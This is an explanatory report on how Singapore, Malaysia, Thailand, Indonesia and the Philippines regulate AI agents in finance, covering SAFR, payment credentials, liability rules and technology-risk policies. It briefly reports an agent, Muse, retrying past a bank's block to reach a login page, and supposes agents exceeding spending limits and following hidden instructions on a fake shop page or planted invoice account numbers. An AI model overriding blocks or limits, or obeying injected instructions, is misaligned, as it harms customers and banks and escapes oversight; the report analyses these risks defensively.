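According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. A bank that ignores it isn't breaking a rule or going against anything MAS has told firms to do.

Some commentators expect this to change. In *Singapore*, a commentary on the white paper, Charltons Quantum argues that MAS has repeatedly developed voluntary guidance with the industry and later expected firms to follow it, citing the FEAT principles, Veritas and MindForge. It advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. Singh, in *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, predicts that examiners will test banks against SAFR on site. He runs a company that advises businesses on AI, so he stands to gain if banks take SAFR seriously.

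MAS has some precedent for turning part of SAFR into an expectation, since its AI risk management guidelines grew out of good practices it had described at selected banks. But those practices were general, while SAFR describes a particular arrangement of software. MAS would therefore more likely ask firms to check high-risk actions before execution and keep reliable records than require SAFR's four components by name. It could propose this in its planned 2027 consultation on guidance for agents.

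Even without SAFR, an MAS inspector could ask a bank what prevents its treasury agent from paying the wrong company, because the guidelines cover agents. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* lists the evidence that firms will need: proof that someone authorised each action, proof that exceptions went to a person, and records from which an auditor can reconstruct a decision. A working checkpoint would give a bank all three, which it would otherwise have to produce another way.

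### The Future of Finance Institute

MAS has invited more firms to join the BuildFin.ai work group and help write later versions of SAFR. It has also assigned the Future of Finance Institute, a new body it announced on 25 June 2026, to support trials.

The institute will collect case studies and guidance, coordinate joint projects, run sandboxes for testing new technology, and produce toolkits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches institute to drive AI finance innovation* (2026). Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Launches Future of Finance Institute (FFI)* reports that the toolkits will include guides to deploying agents with appropriate safeguards. These guides could help a small payment company that wants a checkpoint but has nobody who can build one from a 22-page specification.

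MAS will continue to make policy and regulate, so the institute can't penalise anyone. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the institute began work on 3 November under an interim chief executive, Alan Lim, who also remains head of MAS's financial infrastructure and AI office. Given Lim's two roles, firms may reasonably read the institute's advice as a hint of what MAS wants.

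On 18 November, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong announced three national AI missions for finance, one of which is to let agents make transactions safely. He said that agents must work within defined authority and limits, and that institutions remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf (Chiang, 2026, *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). MAS is also developing a "know your agent" protocol for agents that customers bring to their banks (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

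As part of the mission, the institute will set up an Agentic Money Sandbox, where financial institutions can test agents that make transactions with digital money within set limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). Gan also spoke of tests of conditions built into the transaction itself. The bank might give the treasury agent digital money that can only move to approved suppliers. If the checkpoint mistakenly released a payment to anyone else, the transfer would still fail. But if the checkpoint and the digital money relied on the same list of approved suppliers, an attacker who had already added an account to it could get past both.

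The sandbox could also provide the measurements missing from the public accounts of SAFR. The institute could plant split payments, false invoices and faulty rules among ordinary transactions, then publish how many bad payments each design stopped and how many good ones it sent to a person. The second number would help a bank decide how many reviewers it needs.

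## Who is responsible when a customer's own agent moves money?

In his Singapore FinTech Festival keynote on 19 November 2026, *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026), MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun advised people not to give personal AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. Tan reported him as saying that some users were already doing so despite "insufficient assurance of safety".

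Banks deployed the agents described in earlier sections, so they could test them and put a checkpoint like SAFR's in front of the payment system. A personal agent acts for the customer, and a technology company usually runs it. The bank neither chose nor tested it and may not know it exists. MAS holds firms accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver, but a customer's own agent isn't part of the bank's service.

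Chia pointed out that a bank can't tell whether a customer's agent has full authorisation, or whether it is following the customer's instructions. According to Goh, Chia also asked who is responsible if the agent gets a transaction wrong. Singapore's rules on electronic payments don't clearly assign responsibility, because MAS wrote them for payments made by people.

### Agents at the login page

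The warning came after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in Singapore in October 2026. Muse can book flights and make reservations, and Meta says it always requests confirmation before buying anything or sending an email. Its actions may still surprise users. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a man who let Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, he received an alarming update about a buyer he didn't know.

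On 6 November, three Singapore agencies, including IMDA and CSA, published advice for users of personal agents. They advised users not to give agents access to bank accounts and not to share passwords, card details or one-time passwords. An agent that manages someone's email may be able to read one-time passwords sent there, so the agencies suggested receiving them at a separate address. They also said that users remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable for them, depending on the circumstances and the law (Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*).

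OCBC and Standard Chartered try to block these agents, while DBS wouldn't say whether it does. When Koh and Chee reported on OCBC's block, their newspaper asked Muse to open an OCBC account. The bank's website denied access at first, but Muse kept trying without further prompting until it reached the login page, then asked the user for her credentials. The test shows that a bank can't assume its block will catch every attempt, although Muse got no further than the login page and may not have been able to move money.

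### A shared password or a separate credential

An agent can access a customer's money in two main ways. It can log in with her password, or it can use its own credential that the bank or card network recognises.

| | Agent logs in as the customer | Agent has its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | The customer's login details | An identified agent acting for the customer |
| What the agent can do | Almost anything the customer can do online | Only what its permission covers |
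| Spending limit | The customer's own limit | A separate limit, which can be much lower |
| How the customer stops it | She changes her password | She cancels the agent's permission |
| What the bank's records show | A payment by the customer | A payment by the agent |

Suppose a customer can transfer S$5,000 a day. If she shares her password with an agent, it can transfer that much too, and may be able to raise the limit. She can tell it to spend no more than S$200, but if the agent had its own credential, the bank could enforce that limit.

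Visa demonstrated a version of the second route at the festival, using a phone bill. Chee (2026), in *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills*, describes how it works:

1. The customer types a request to pay the bill.
2. The agent confirms the amount and the card with her.
3. Her phone scans her face to verify that she approves.
4. The agent receives a token (a random code tied to her device) and a one-time code for this payment. It never receives her card details.
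5. The payment goes through only if the amount is the one she approved.

A thief who stole both codes couldn't use them to pay anyone else. But the customer still has to notice if the agent has picked the wrong bill. She also has to approve each payment, so the agent saves her some typing and a few logins but can't pay her bills without her. If Visa or a bank later drops the face scan for small payments, the spending limit will matter more.

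A bank also needs a way to recognise agents from many different companies. In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). MAS plans a protocol of the same name for the next phase of SAFR. According to Goh, it would give a bank information about who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do and give it a dedicated secure channel. Reliability will probably be the hardest of these to establish, because test results from one setting are a poor guide to performance in another.

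### Pilots and plans

AXS, a Singapore company that handles payments to more than 800 billing organisations, plans to let customers pay through agents using Visa and Mastercard cards. Customers will be able to set payment limits and choose which transactions to allow. AXS also plans a trial with the assistant in Grab's app, but it hasn't given a launch date for the consumer service.

Paying bills is a sensible first task for a customer's agent. The biller is usually a known organisation, such as a hospital or a power company, and the bill states the amount. If the agent pays the wrong bill, the customer has a good chance of getting the money back. An agent can make many more kinds of mistakes when shopping, because it may also have to choose the product and the seller.

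The Agentic Money Sandbox will start with two uses. In the first, a company's agent monitors its cash and upcoming bills, decides when to move money, and moves it using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company sets the agent's mandate, and the bank sets the terms for accepting each instruction. In the second, customers' agents make payments with tokenised deposits or stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). Banks and payment companies check each agent's identity and authority before carrying out its instructions.

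These are plans and a demonstration, so they provide no figures on wrong payments or disputes. DBS and Standard Chartered are at an earlier stage. DBS is studying how customers could use agents for lower-risk transactions, and Standard Chartered is designing a route for organisations' agents. OpenAI announced on 13 November that its dots agent would be able to pay with American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards, initially only for customers in the United States.

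### The wrong phone

The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) uses the example of asking an agent to buy a new phone. Suppose a customer in Singapore gives her agent her bank password and asks it to find a particular phone for no more than S$1,400. The agent misreads the listing, buys a different model for S$2,000 and pays by bank transfer. The shop is genuine, sends what the agent ordered and doesn't accept returns.

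MAS covers such disputes in its E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, which it last revised substantially in December 2024. They apply to individuals' bank accounts and e-wallets. The guidelines define an unauthorised transaction as one that a person initiates without the knowledge and consent of anyone entitled to use the account.

This definition fits the phone purchase badly. The customer consented to a purchase, but not to this one, and no other person initiated the payment. The bank would probably argue that she authorised it, since she gave the agent her password and told it to buy a phone. If that argument succeeds, she bears the whole S$2,000 loss, less whatever she can recover from the shop or the agent's provider.

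Even if she persuades the bank that the payment was unauthorised, she may still be liable. The guidelines also tell users not to disclose passwords voluntarily to a third party unless the bank instructs them to. A customer who deliberately ignores this may count as reckless, and she is liable if her recklessness was the main cause of the loss. Her liability is capped at her transfer limit, so with a limit of S$5,000 she could be liable for up to that amount.

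DBS chief executive Tan Su Shan said in November that every bank now has to look at whether its terms treat a customer's agent as a first or third party. Under the guidelines, the customer could bear the loss either way. A payment made by a first-party agent counts as authorised by the customer, and letting a third-party agent log in breaks the rule on passwords.

She would be better placed if the agent had its own credential and the bank had agreed to a limit of S$1,400. A payment of S$2,000 should then fail. If the bank's system let it through, she could argue that the bank caused the loss. The guidelines protect a customer from losses the bank causes if she has met her own duties. They also protect a careful customer from up to S$1,000 of losses caused by another third party, which wouldn't cover the whole price of the phone.

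The bank should normally finish investigating within 21 business days, or 45 if the case is complicated. A customer who disagrees with the result can go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, an independent body that mediates and decides disputes between consumers and financial firms. The Centre might well be more generous to a customer whose agent had ignored a clear limit.

Card payments mostly follow a different route. Visa will handle disputes over agents' payments under its existing rules, and it told Chee that it was considering changes but hadn't made any. Those rules help when a thief uses a card or a shop sends the wrong goods, but they help less when the agent orders the wrong goods and the shop delivers what was ordered. Visa plans to keep a tamper-proof record of the agent's steps, which could show whether the customer approved S$2,000 or the agent made a mistake.

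### When someone tricks the agent

Now suppose the agent visits a fake shop whose page contains hidden instructions to send S$2,000 to a fraudster. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which MAS and IMDA introduced in December 2024, banks and telecom companies may have to pay for losses from certain phishing scams. The typical victim receives a message that seems to come from a real organisation, follows a link and enters her login details on a fake website. The fraudster then uses them to take her money.

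The framework sets an order for deciding who pays, starting with the bank. The bank must pay the full loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, offering a way to freeze the account at any hour, or imposing a 12-hour wait on high-risk activities after someone sets up a new digital security token. If the bank met its duties but a telecom company failed to block scam text messages as required, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss but can still take the case to the disputes centre.

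The framework doesn't cover victims who knowingly send the money themselves, as in investment and romance scams. So Singapore's rules deal with people who authorised a payment and with people whom a fraudster tricked into giving away their credentials. The customer with the fake shop fits neither description well, since she didn't intend to pay the fraudster and nobody deceived her. The table shows how the outcome could change with small differences in the facts:

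| What happened | Who would probably bear the S$2,000 |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood and bought the wrong phone | The customer |
| Hidden text led the agent to pay a fake shop | The customer, since she shared her password |
| The customer entered her password on a fake bank website, and a thief used it | The bank if it failed in a duty, then the telecom company, otherwise the customer |
| The agent entered her password on the same website | Unclear, because the framework is about deceived consumers |

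The same website could cause both of the last two losses. MAS and IMDA could settle the matter by stating whether deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer. If it does, banks will want some protection against paying for losses caused by agents they have told customers not to use.

Some of the framework's safeguards also work less well when the customer has an agent. Even if the bank sends its alert promptly, the agent might file it in a folder the customer never opens. Banks must also look for payments that rapidly drain an account, but this duty covers accounts with at least S$50,000 and applies when more than half of the balance leaves within a day. A single payment of S$2,000 would be at most 4% of such a balance, so it would not trigger the duty on its own.

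### How the Philippines would differ

In the Philippines, the Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 makes banks responsible for some scam losses. A bank must return a customer's lost money if it failed to maintain adequate risk controls or to exercise the highest degree of diligence. The law also lets banks hold disputed funds for up to 30 days while they investigate. In the fake shop case, a hold might give the customer time to recover the money before the fraudster withdrew it.

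The Philippine customer would be no better off than the Singaporean in the case of the wrong phone, since the shop committed no fraud. The law's restitution provisions might not cover even the fake shop. The offence of "social engineering" involves obtaining someone's sensitive information through deception and using it to get into their account. A fraudster who uses hidden text to make an agent send a payment doesn't need to obtain any information. So the Philippine customer may have a stronger claim than the Singaporean if her agent gives away her password, but perhaps not if it only sends the money.

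### Who should pay?

The case for leaving the loss with customers is that they chose the agent, gave it instructions and benefit when it works. If someone else always paid, they would have little reason to set sensible limits or check what they approved. Singapore's authorities have also told customers not to share their passwords.

But a customer can do little to judge an agent's reliability. UOB's head of innovation, Lee Zhu Kuang, told Koh and Chee that customers may turn to AI services for convenience without fully understanding the implications. The argument for holding the customer responsible is stronger for companies, which can employ people to test an agent. MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong said that enterprises, as well as financial institutions, remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf (Chiang). That suggests a company would normally be responsible for its own treasury agent,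 but it doesn't settle whether an individual would be responsible for an agent used through a phone app.

A bank can spread losses across many customers. Suppose 100,000 of its customers each make ten payments a month through agents, one payment in 10,000 is wrong, and the average loss is S$200:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × S$200 = S$20,000 a month

That is 20 cents per customer, while a single S$2,000 loss could be more than someone's monthly rent. The bank can also cut losses by setting limits. Visa is working on giving banks more data about agents' payments, so a bank could, for example, cap the number of payments to one biller in a month.

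However, the calculation assumes that mistakes happen independently. If an attacker found an instruction that worked on one popular agent and used it to take S$2,000 from each of 1% of those customers, the bank would lose S$2 million, perhaps in a day. The bank couldn't fix the agent, so its safest response would be to block agents entirely. Several banks already do this, even though they aren't liable for such losses. One of them, JPMorgan Chase, also stops agents from using its customers' credit cards.

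The agent's provider is the only one of the three that can fix the agent. It can also see failures across all its users, so it might notice an attack long before any single bank. Making it pay for losses would give it a strong reason to watch for attacks and fix the agent. But some mistakes come from vague instructions, and a provider shouldn't have to pay because a customer asked for "a good phone" and disliked the result. The provider may also be a foreign company that MAS doesn't supervise, with terms of service that limit what it owes. Sumyutha Sivamani, a lawyer at RPC Premier Law, told Koh and Chee that responsibility in Singapore could fall on the consumer, the AI company or the merchant, among others.

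A fairer rule would probably depend on whether a limit failed and who was meant to enforce it. If the customer set a limit of S$1,400 and the bank agreed to enforce it, the bank should pay if it lets S$2,000 through. If the limit existed only in the agent's own settings and the agent exceeded it, the agent's provider should pay. If the customer allowed purchases of up to S$3,000 without approval, she should normally bear the cost of a bad purchase within that amount.

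This would require a record of the mandate that none of the three could change afterwards. The "know your agent" protocol could provide one if it stored the mandate as well as passing it to the bank. It would also help to decide who refunds the customer while liability is in dispute. The bank is the obvious choice because the customer already has an account there, but it would need a reliable way to recover the money from the provider. Without one, banks would have good reason to keep blocking agents, and customers who still wanted to use them would have to share their passwords.

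## What do regulators in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines require?

Since early 2025, the central banks of Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines and Indonesia's financial services authority (OJK) have each published a non-binding document about AI in finance. As of early December 2026, none of the four regulators appears to have issued rules specifically for AI agents. But each has binding rules on banks' technology, which apply to an agent because it runs on the bank's systems.

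Suppose a regional banking group wants to use the supplier-payment agent in all four countries. Three things might go wrong:

- The agent floods the payment system with repeated requests, and customers can't make transfers for 90 minutes.
- An attacker plants a new account number in an invoice, and the agent sends the money there.
- The agent misreads an invoice and pays a genuine supplier ten times what the bank owes.

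Regulators wrote their technology rules mainly to deal with outages and attacks. The misread invoice was neither, because every system worked, the agent had permission to pay, and the supplier was real. The newer guidance on AI therefore matters more in this case.

### Malaysia

Bank Negara Malaysia published a discussion paper on AI in August 2025. According to HHQ's *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper*, the paper is non-binding. In it, the central bank gives its views on AI's risks and benefits and asks firms questions that will help shape future policy. The bank also considers how its existing rules may need to change, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.

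*Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Financial Sector* (2025), a reply to the paper by the accountancy body ACCA, cites Bank Negara's principles of parity, proportionality and neutrality. Broadly, activities with the same risks should face the same rules, and those rules should be no heavier than the risks justify and shouldn't favour one technology over another. A bank therefore couldn't escape a rule on payments by replacing its conventional software with an agent. But it is hard to tell when two payments carry the same risk, because the transfers look identical even though an agent, unlike conventional software, might have sent one in response to an instruction hidden in an invoice.

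AI was already common in Malaysian finance when the paper came out. In Bank Negara's survey for 2024, 71% of banks and development finance institutions had at least one AI application, up from 56% a year earlier. Among insurers and takaful (Islamic insurance) operators, the share rose from 58% to 77%, according to The Sun. The survey counted any AI application, so it doesn't show how many firms used agents.

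In July 2026 the governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, told financial institutions to make AI a priority for their boards, according to Business Today's *BNM Calls Banks To Put AI On The Board Agenda* (2026). Xinhua's *Technology will not supersede trust in financial sector, Malaysian official says* (2026) reports that he also said regulators would work with the industry to clarify their expectations. So almost a year after the discussion paper, firms were still waiting for some of the detail. The government was also consulting on a national AI bill that month (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026).

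#### The binding technology policy

Malaysian banks must already follow a detailed policy called Risk Management in Technology (RMiT). *BNM Policy on Risk Management in Technology* (Tay and Ko, 2020) identifies three Acts as the legal basis for the June 2020 edition, covering conventional, Islamic and development finance. The policy applies to licensed banks, approved e-money issuers and operators of designated payment systems, among others. Only the paragraphs marked S are binding.

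Bank Negara revised RMiT on 28 November 2025. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology* (2026), the new edition also covers the larger non-bank remittance companies and merchant acquirers, which process payments for shops. A company must comply if it handles at least 5% of its market by either value or number of transactions.

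In March 2026 Bank Negara issued another technology policy, mainly for e-money issuers, merchant acquirers and money services businesses. The policy's requirements vary with a firm's size and complexity, according to The Star's *Bank Negara issues technology risk policy for payment service regulatees* (2026). A small e-wallet company with a payment agent would probably have fewer duties than a large one using an identical agent.

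#### What RMiT would mean for the payment agent

The 2023 edition of RMiT limited unplanned downtime of a critical customer-facing system to two hours per incident and four hours in any 12 months. One 90-minute outage would be within both limits, but three within 12 months would total 4.5 hours and exceed the four-hour limit.

The 2025 edition adds duties to plan capacity and detect failing services, according to PwC's *Updates to the Risk Management in Technology policy document* (2025). It also requires stand-in processing, a backup that keeps a service running when the main system fails, for the services that customers would find hardest to replace. PwC gives a deadline of 30 September 2027 and says the backup needs fraud controls. If an agent's payments moved to a backup system that lacked the approved list of suppliers, an attacker could use an outage to get the agent to pay an unapproved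 one.

RMiT also has new provisions on fraud. *The next phase of RMiT*, by Lim and Foong, lists behavioural analytics, device profiling and the detection of mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. If the planted account number belonged to a suspected mule, the bank holding the account might freeze it even though the agent had not detected the fraud. PwC also advises firms to prepare to revoke credentials quickly after suspected fraud. That would stop the agent from sending a second payment, though it wouldn't recover the first.

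None of this helps much with the misread invoice. The closest provision is probably RMiT's advice on access control. The 2023 edition recommended giving users the least access their jobs require and using dual control, in which at least two people take part in a sensitive task. Bank Negara wrote this advice with people in mind. If an agent prepares a payment, only one person takes part when a clerk approves it, and no one does when a second agent approves it.

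RMiT also fits agents imperfectly on security testing. PwC recommends vulnerability assessments every quarter, penetration tests every year and red-team exercises (simulated attacks) every three years. If a supplier updated the agent's model monthly, the model would change about 36 times between red-team exercises. These tests are also meant mainly to find ways into a system, so the agent could pass them all and still misread amounts.

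The rules on suppliers are more useful. PwC says firms must investigate and continuously monitor all their service providers and subcontractors, and that their contracts must require suppliers to disclose incidents immediately. A firm using the payment agent would therefore have to investigate the company that sold it and probably the one that developed its model.

#### Who answers for the agent?

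Abdul Rasheed said in his July speech that "responsibility cannot be delegated to an algorithm." Bank Negara's Responsibility Mapping framework, under which firms assign key responsibilities to named senior managers, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulation Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia*. A bank with a payment agent could use the framework to record who answers for the agent's mistakes. However, naming a manager doesn't create a step where a person approves payments, so the manager can be responsible for 2,000 payments a day without seeing any of them.

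Under the Financial Services Act, Bank Negara can fine a company up to RM5 million for breaching RMiT, whereas ignoring the discussion paper breaks no rule. Lim and Foong report recent penalties for long disruptions to online banking, cash machines and payments, slow recovery, and weak security controls. They work for a consultancy that helps firms comply with RMiT, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but they refer to actual enforcement cases. None of the cases they describe is about a decision made by AI.

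Malaysia's largest bank, Maybank, is cautious for its own reasons. Ang (2026) reports in *Maybank's tech chief isn't rushing to put agentic AI* that its chief technology officer, Giorgio Migliarina, wants agents to be auditable and predictable before customers use them. Keeping agents away from customers reduces some risks, but the supplier-payment agent, which customers would not use, could still lose the bank's money.

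### Thailand

The Bank of Thailand published its final AI guidelines almost 13 months before MAS did. It consulted on a draft from 12 to 30 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bank of Thailand closes consultation on draft Policy on Risk Management*, and issued the final version on 12 September, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025).

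The guidelines cover banks and other financial institutions, special financial institutions (state-owned lenders with public-policy roles) and payment providers. They apply to AI that a firm builds or gets from others, according to the Mondaq copy of the Tilleke & Gibbins article. The same guidelines would therefore apply to a bank and an e-wallet company that bought the same payment agent. They would not cover insurers and securities firms, because other regulators supervise those firms.

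#### How binding are the guidelines?

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) describes the guidance as voluntary. Some other descriptions sound stricter. Thales' *Bank of Thailand AI Risk Management Guidelines* identifies it as Policy Guideline No. BOT.3.5994/2568 (2568 is 2025 in the Thai calendar) and offers firms help with "complying". Thales sells security products, so it benefits if banks think the guidance is mandatory.

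Both descriptions are partly true, because the central bank that wrote the guidelines also supervises the banks and may well ask why one of them didn't follow its advice.

#### What the guidelines ask for

Thailand's draft AI risk guidelines for the financial sector have two parts. The first covers governance and draws on the FEAT principles that MAS adopted in 2018. The draft called for a policy on AI use and for board-level governance, according to MLex's *Thailand seeks public consultation on AI risk guidelines for financial sector* (2025). The second part covers data, model development and cybersecurity. The draft also includes testing requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert.

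The Bank of Thailand based its approach to risk on how a firm uses AI. A bank could therefore rate its payment agent separately from a staff assistant built on the same model, as it could under MAS's materiality assessment.

The approach can fail if the bank describes the agent's uses too broadly. Suppose the bank approves "supplier payments" when the agent can send up to 20,000 baht, and an engineer later raises the limit to 2 million baht. The use still has the same name, but a mistake could cost 100 times as much, so a higher limit should lead to a new assessment.

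The guidelines apply to AI systems in general, so they cover the payment agent without a separate chapter on agents. A bank would have to decide for itself what accountability means when the agent pays an invoice. For example, it might require a clerk's approval for any new supplier or unusually large bill, and make a named manager responsible for all other payments.

#### Existing technology rules

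Thai banks must also follow the Bank of Thailand's 2019 regulations on IT risk. These make a bank's board responsible for overseeing IT risk and require independent risk management and audit functions. They would apply to the outage and to the planted account number if weak controls contributed to either.

For the misread invoice, the voluntary guidelines are probably more useful than the binding regulations, because they cover how a firm develops and tests its AI. A bank could follow them by testing the agent on several hundred old invoices, including smudged and badly scanned ones. If the bank tested nothing and overpaid a supplier, the Bank of Thailand would have to show that the bank had also broken a binding rule, such as one on risk management, before penalising it.

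### Indonesia

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, launched an AI governance guide for commercial banks on 29 April 2025 (OJK, 2025). The guide doesn't cover insurers, online lenders or securities firms, which OJK also supervises.

OJK's guide, *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking*, has more than 200 pages in Indonesian and English and includes frameworks for IT governance and AI auditing. An April 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking* (2026), still describes it as an initiative to guide banks, so OJK doesn't seem to have made it binding in its first year.

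OJK says its guide, *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banks* (2025), covers "advanced AI systems", a term broad enough to include agents. OJK intends it to complement existing rules, including a 2022 regulation on banks' use of information technology.

#### Would a payment agent count as high-risk?

According to PwC (2025), the guide's steps for managing risk include mapping an AI system's risks, measuring them and then assigning resources to manage them. These steps come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide also presents the risk classes of the European Union's AI Act.

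The European classes suit some banking uses better than others. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. These uses can shut people out of essential services. Paying a bank's own suppliers isn't on the list, so a bank that copied the European classes could rate its payment agent below a credit model that only produces a score for an officer to consider.

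The American steps would help correct this. The bank would map the agent's risks, noting that it reads emails from strangers and can send money. To measure those risks, it might count how often the agent pays the wrong amount or follows a planted instruction. It could then set spending limits and approval points. A bank that did this properly would probably conclude that the agent needs strict controls, whatever its European class.

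#### Two boards and two regulators

Indonesian companies have a board of directors, which runs the business, and a board of commissioners, which supervises the directors. PwC says both boards have important roles under the guide, and those roles must fit OJK's 2023 regulation on bank governance. The directors might approve the payment agent's spending limit and name a manager to run the agent. The commissioners could ask for evidence that the limit works, such as the number of payments the system had blocked. Neither board would approve individual payments, so the bank would still have to decide when the agent must stop for a clerk's approval.

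The agent's work also falls partly under Bank Indonesia, the central bank, which oversees payments and has its own binding rules on information security and cyber resilience for payment providers. An e-wallet company that used the same agent would answer to Bank Indonesia, and OJK's guide would not cover it.

#### What a bank must do after a failure

The 2022 technology regulation requires banks to manage IT risk, test their cyber resilience and report serious IT incidents to OJK. A bank has 24 hours from learning of an incident to send an initial notice and five working days to send a full report. The 90-minute outage would probably qualify, and the planted account number might too if the bank's systems had let the attack through.

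The misread invoice might not count as an IT incident. If the bank noticed the mistake and the supplier returned the money, OJK might never hear of it, even if the same model had caused overpayments at other banks.

OJK monitors banks' compliance with the 2022 technology regulation and with another on digital services (Herlinawati and Adji, 2025). It can respond to a breach of the technology regulation with a written warning and, if the bank still doesn't comply, with measures such as a ban on new products. It has no comparable power over a bank that merely ignores the AI guide. But the guide is detailed enough that an inspector could take questions from it, and a bank that had ignored it might struggle to answer them.

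### The Philippines

In early 2025, the Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), was drafting AI regulations. Melchor Plabasan, a senior director, said they would focus on ethical use and on the accuracy of tools that help firms make decisions, according to the Inquirer's *BSP drafting new rules to temper risks from AI*. In January 2026, a lawyer was still considering in *AI and the finance sector* what the regulations might contain (Dominguez, 2026). On 24 June, the BSP issued voluntary governance principles in Memorandum No. M-2026-031.

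#### Voluntary, but expected

The BSP describes its AI governance principles as non-binding and says that it "does not endorse or prohibit specific technologies or tools", Cigaral reports in *BSP sets AI governance framework for banks*. But they are also "minimum supervisory expectations", according to BitPinas' *BSP Issues AI Governance Principles for Financial Institutions*. Baker McKenzie (2026) likewise describes them as both voluntary and a statement of what supervisors expect.

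In practice, the principles probably work much like the MAS guidelines, as expectations that a supervisor considers without penalising firms for every departure. A summary by the law firm DivinaLaw (2026) mixes advisory and mandatory language, saying that firms are "recommended" to develop AI policies but "shall" put controls in place throughout an AI system's life.

The memorandum covers every institution the BSP supervises, including banks, e-money issuers and payment operators. Firms should match their controls to the scale, complexity and materiality of their AI and to their risk profile, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP issues voluntary AI rules for banks, financial firms* (2026). A rural bank with one chatbot could have much lighter controls than a national bank with agents in its payments department.

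#### From principles to a payment

The BSP's five principles are sustainability, transparency, accountability, responsibility and security, or STARS. Fintech News Philippines describes the controls that go with them. The table applies some of these to the payment agent, although the BSP doesn't use this example:

| Principle | What the BSP asks for | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Efficient AI that puts people first | Use conventional software for invoices that always have the same format |
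| Transparency | An inventory of AI and enough records for an audit | List the agent and log every tool it uses |
| Accountability | Clear oversight roles, from technical teams to the board | Name the manager who can suspend the agent |
| Responsibility | Checks for bias and respect for privacy | Check whether the agent delays small suppliers' invoices more often |
| Security | Regular tests against attacks that target AI | Plant false account numbers in test invoices |

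The BSP also recommends controls at five stages: planning, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. During validation, a team separate from the developers should review the system's outputs before launch. This would help with the misread invoice. A separate team might test the agent on a photograph of a crumpled invoice, which developers who built it around neat digital ones might not try.

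After launch, firms should monitor their AI for bias and hallucination (producing false information). The bank could check the payment agent by comparing each payment with its purchase order instead of relying on the agent's own report.

#### Sharing responsibility with vendors

The principles also cover companies that support a bank's AI. Under the BSP's shared-responsibility model, each party's responsibility depends on what it can control. For the payment agent, the AI model's developer controls updates, the software vendor controls how the agent connects to other systems, and the bank controls the spending limit.

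MAS puts more weight on the financial firm, which remains accountable for third-party AI in its services. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the BSP can inspect a bank much more easily than an AI developer in another country. Some failures also have more than one cause. If a developer's faulty update made the agent add a zero to an invoice and the bank had set no payment limit, either the developer or the bank could have prevented the loss.

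#### People decide, but what exactly?

At a July 2026 summit on moving AI projects from pilots into daily operations, BSP governor Eli Remolona said people must decide how AI is used and which outcomes matter most. Newsbytes.PH's *BSP urges banks to manage risks as AI use expands* (2026) reports his remarks and those of his deputy, Lyn Javier, who said the BSP would work to ensure safeguards for consumers.

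A bank could satisfy Remolona's principle whether its board sets a payment limit once or its clerks approve every payment. Remolona, like Abdul Rasheed in Malaysia, was speaking about responsibility in general, and neither governor's statement specifies when an agent must stop and ask for approval.

#### The binding rules behind the principles

The BSP's existing framework for managing IT risk is binding and still applies to AI. According to BitPinas, it covers information security, outsourcing and project management. The BSP's reporting rules require firms to notify it of major cyber incidents and disruptions within two hours of discovering them. A long outage of the payment agent, or a successful attack on it, could therefore get the BSP involved quickly.

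The two-hour reporting deadline starts only when someone discovers the incident. If the agent misread one invoice a day and nobody noticed until the accounts closed at the end of the month, it would have made about 30 wrong payments. The bank might decide that these weren't a major incident, since no system had failed. Good monitoring would reduce the loss more than fast reporting would.

The BSP has also proposed a circular on model risk. According to BusinessWorld's *BSP plans guidelines to manage risks from firms' use of models*, the draft covers the risk of loss from flaws in how firms design, develop, implement or use models for analysis and important decisions. This would fit the misread invoice better than the rules on outages do, but firms would need to know whether an agent counts as a model or only the language model inside it does. If only the language model counted, a bank might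 check how well the model read invoices and overlook the agent's power to pay them.

In a second memorandum, No. M-2026-034, the BSP gives recommendations on cyber threats from the most advanced AI. It encourages firms to use AI in their own defence, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Such defences could help a bank catch an attacker who used AI to write thousands of convincing fake invoices, but they would do little if the bank's own agent misread a genuine one.

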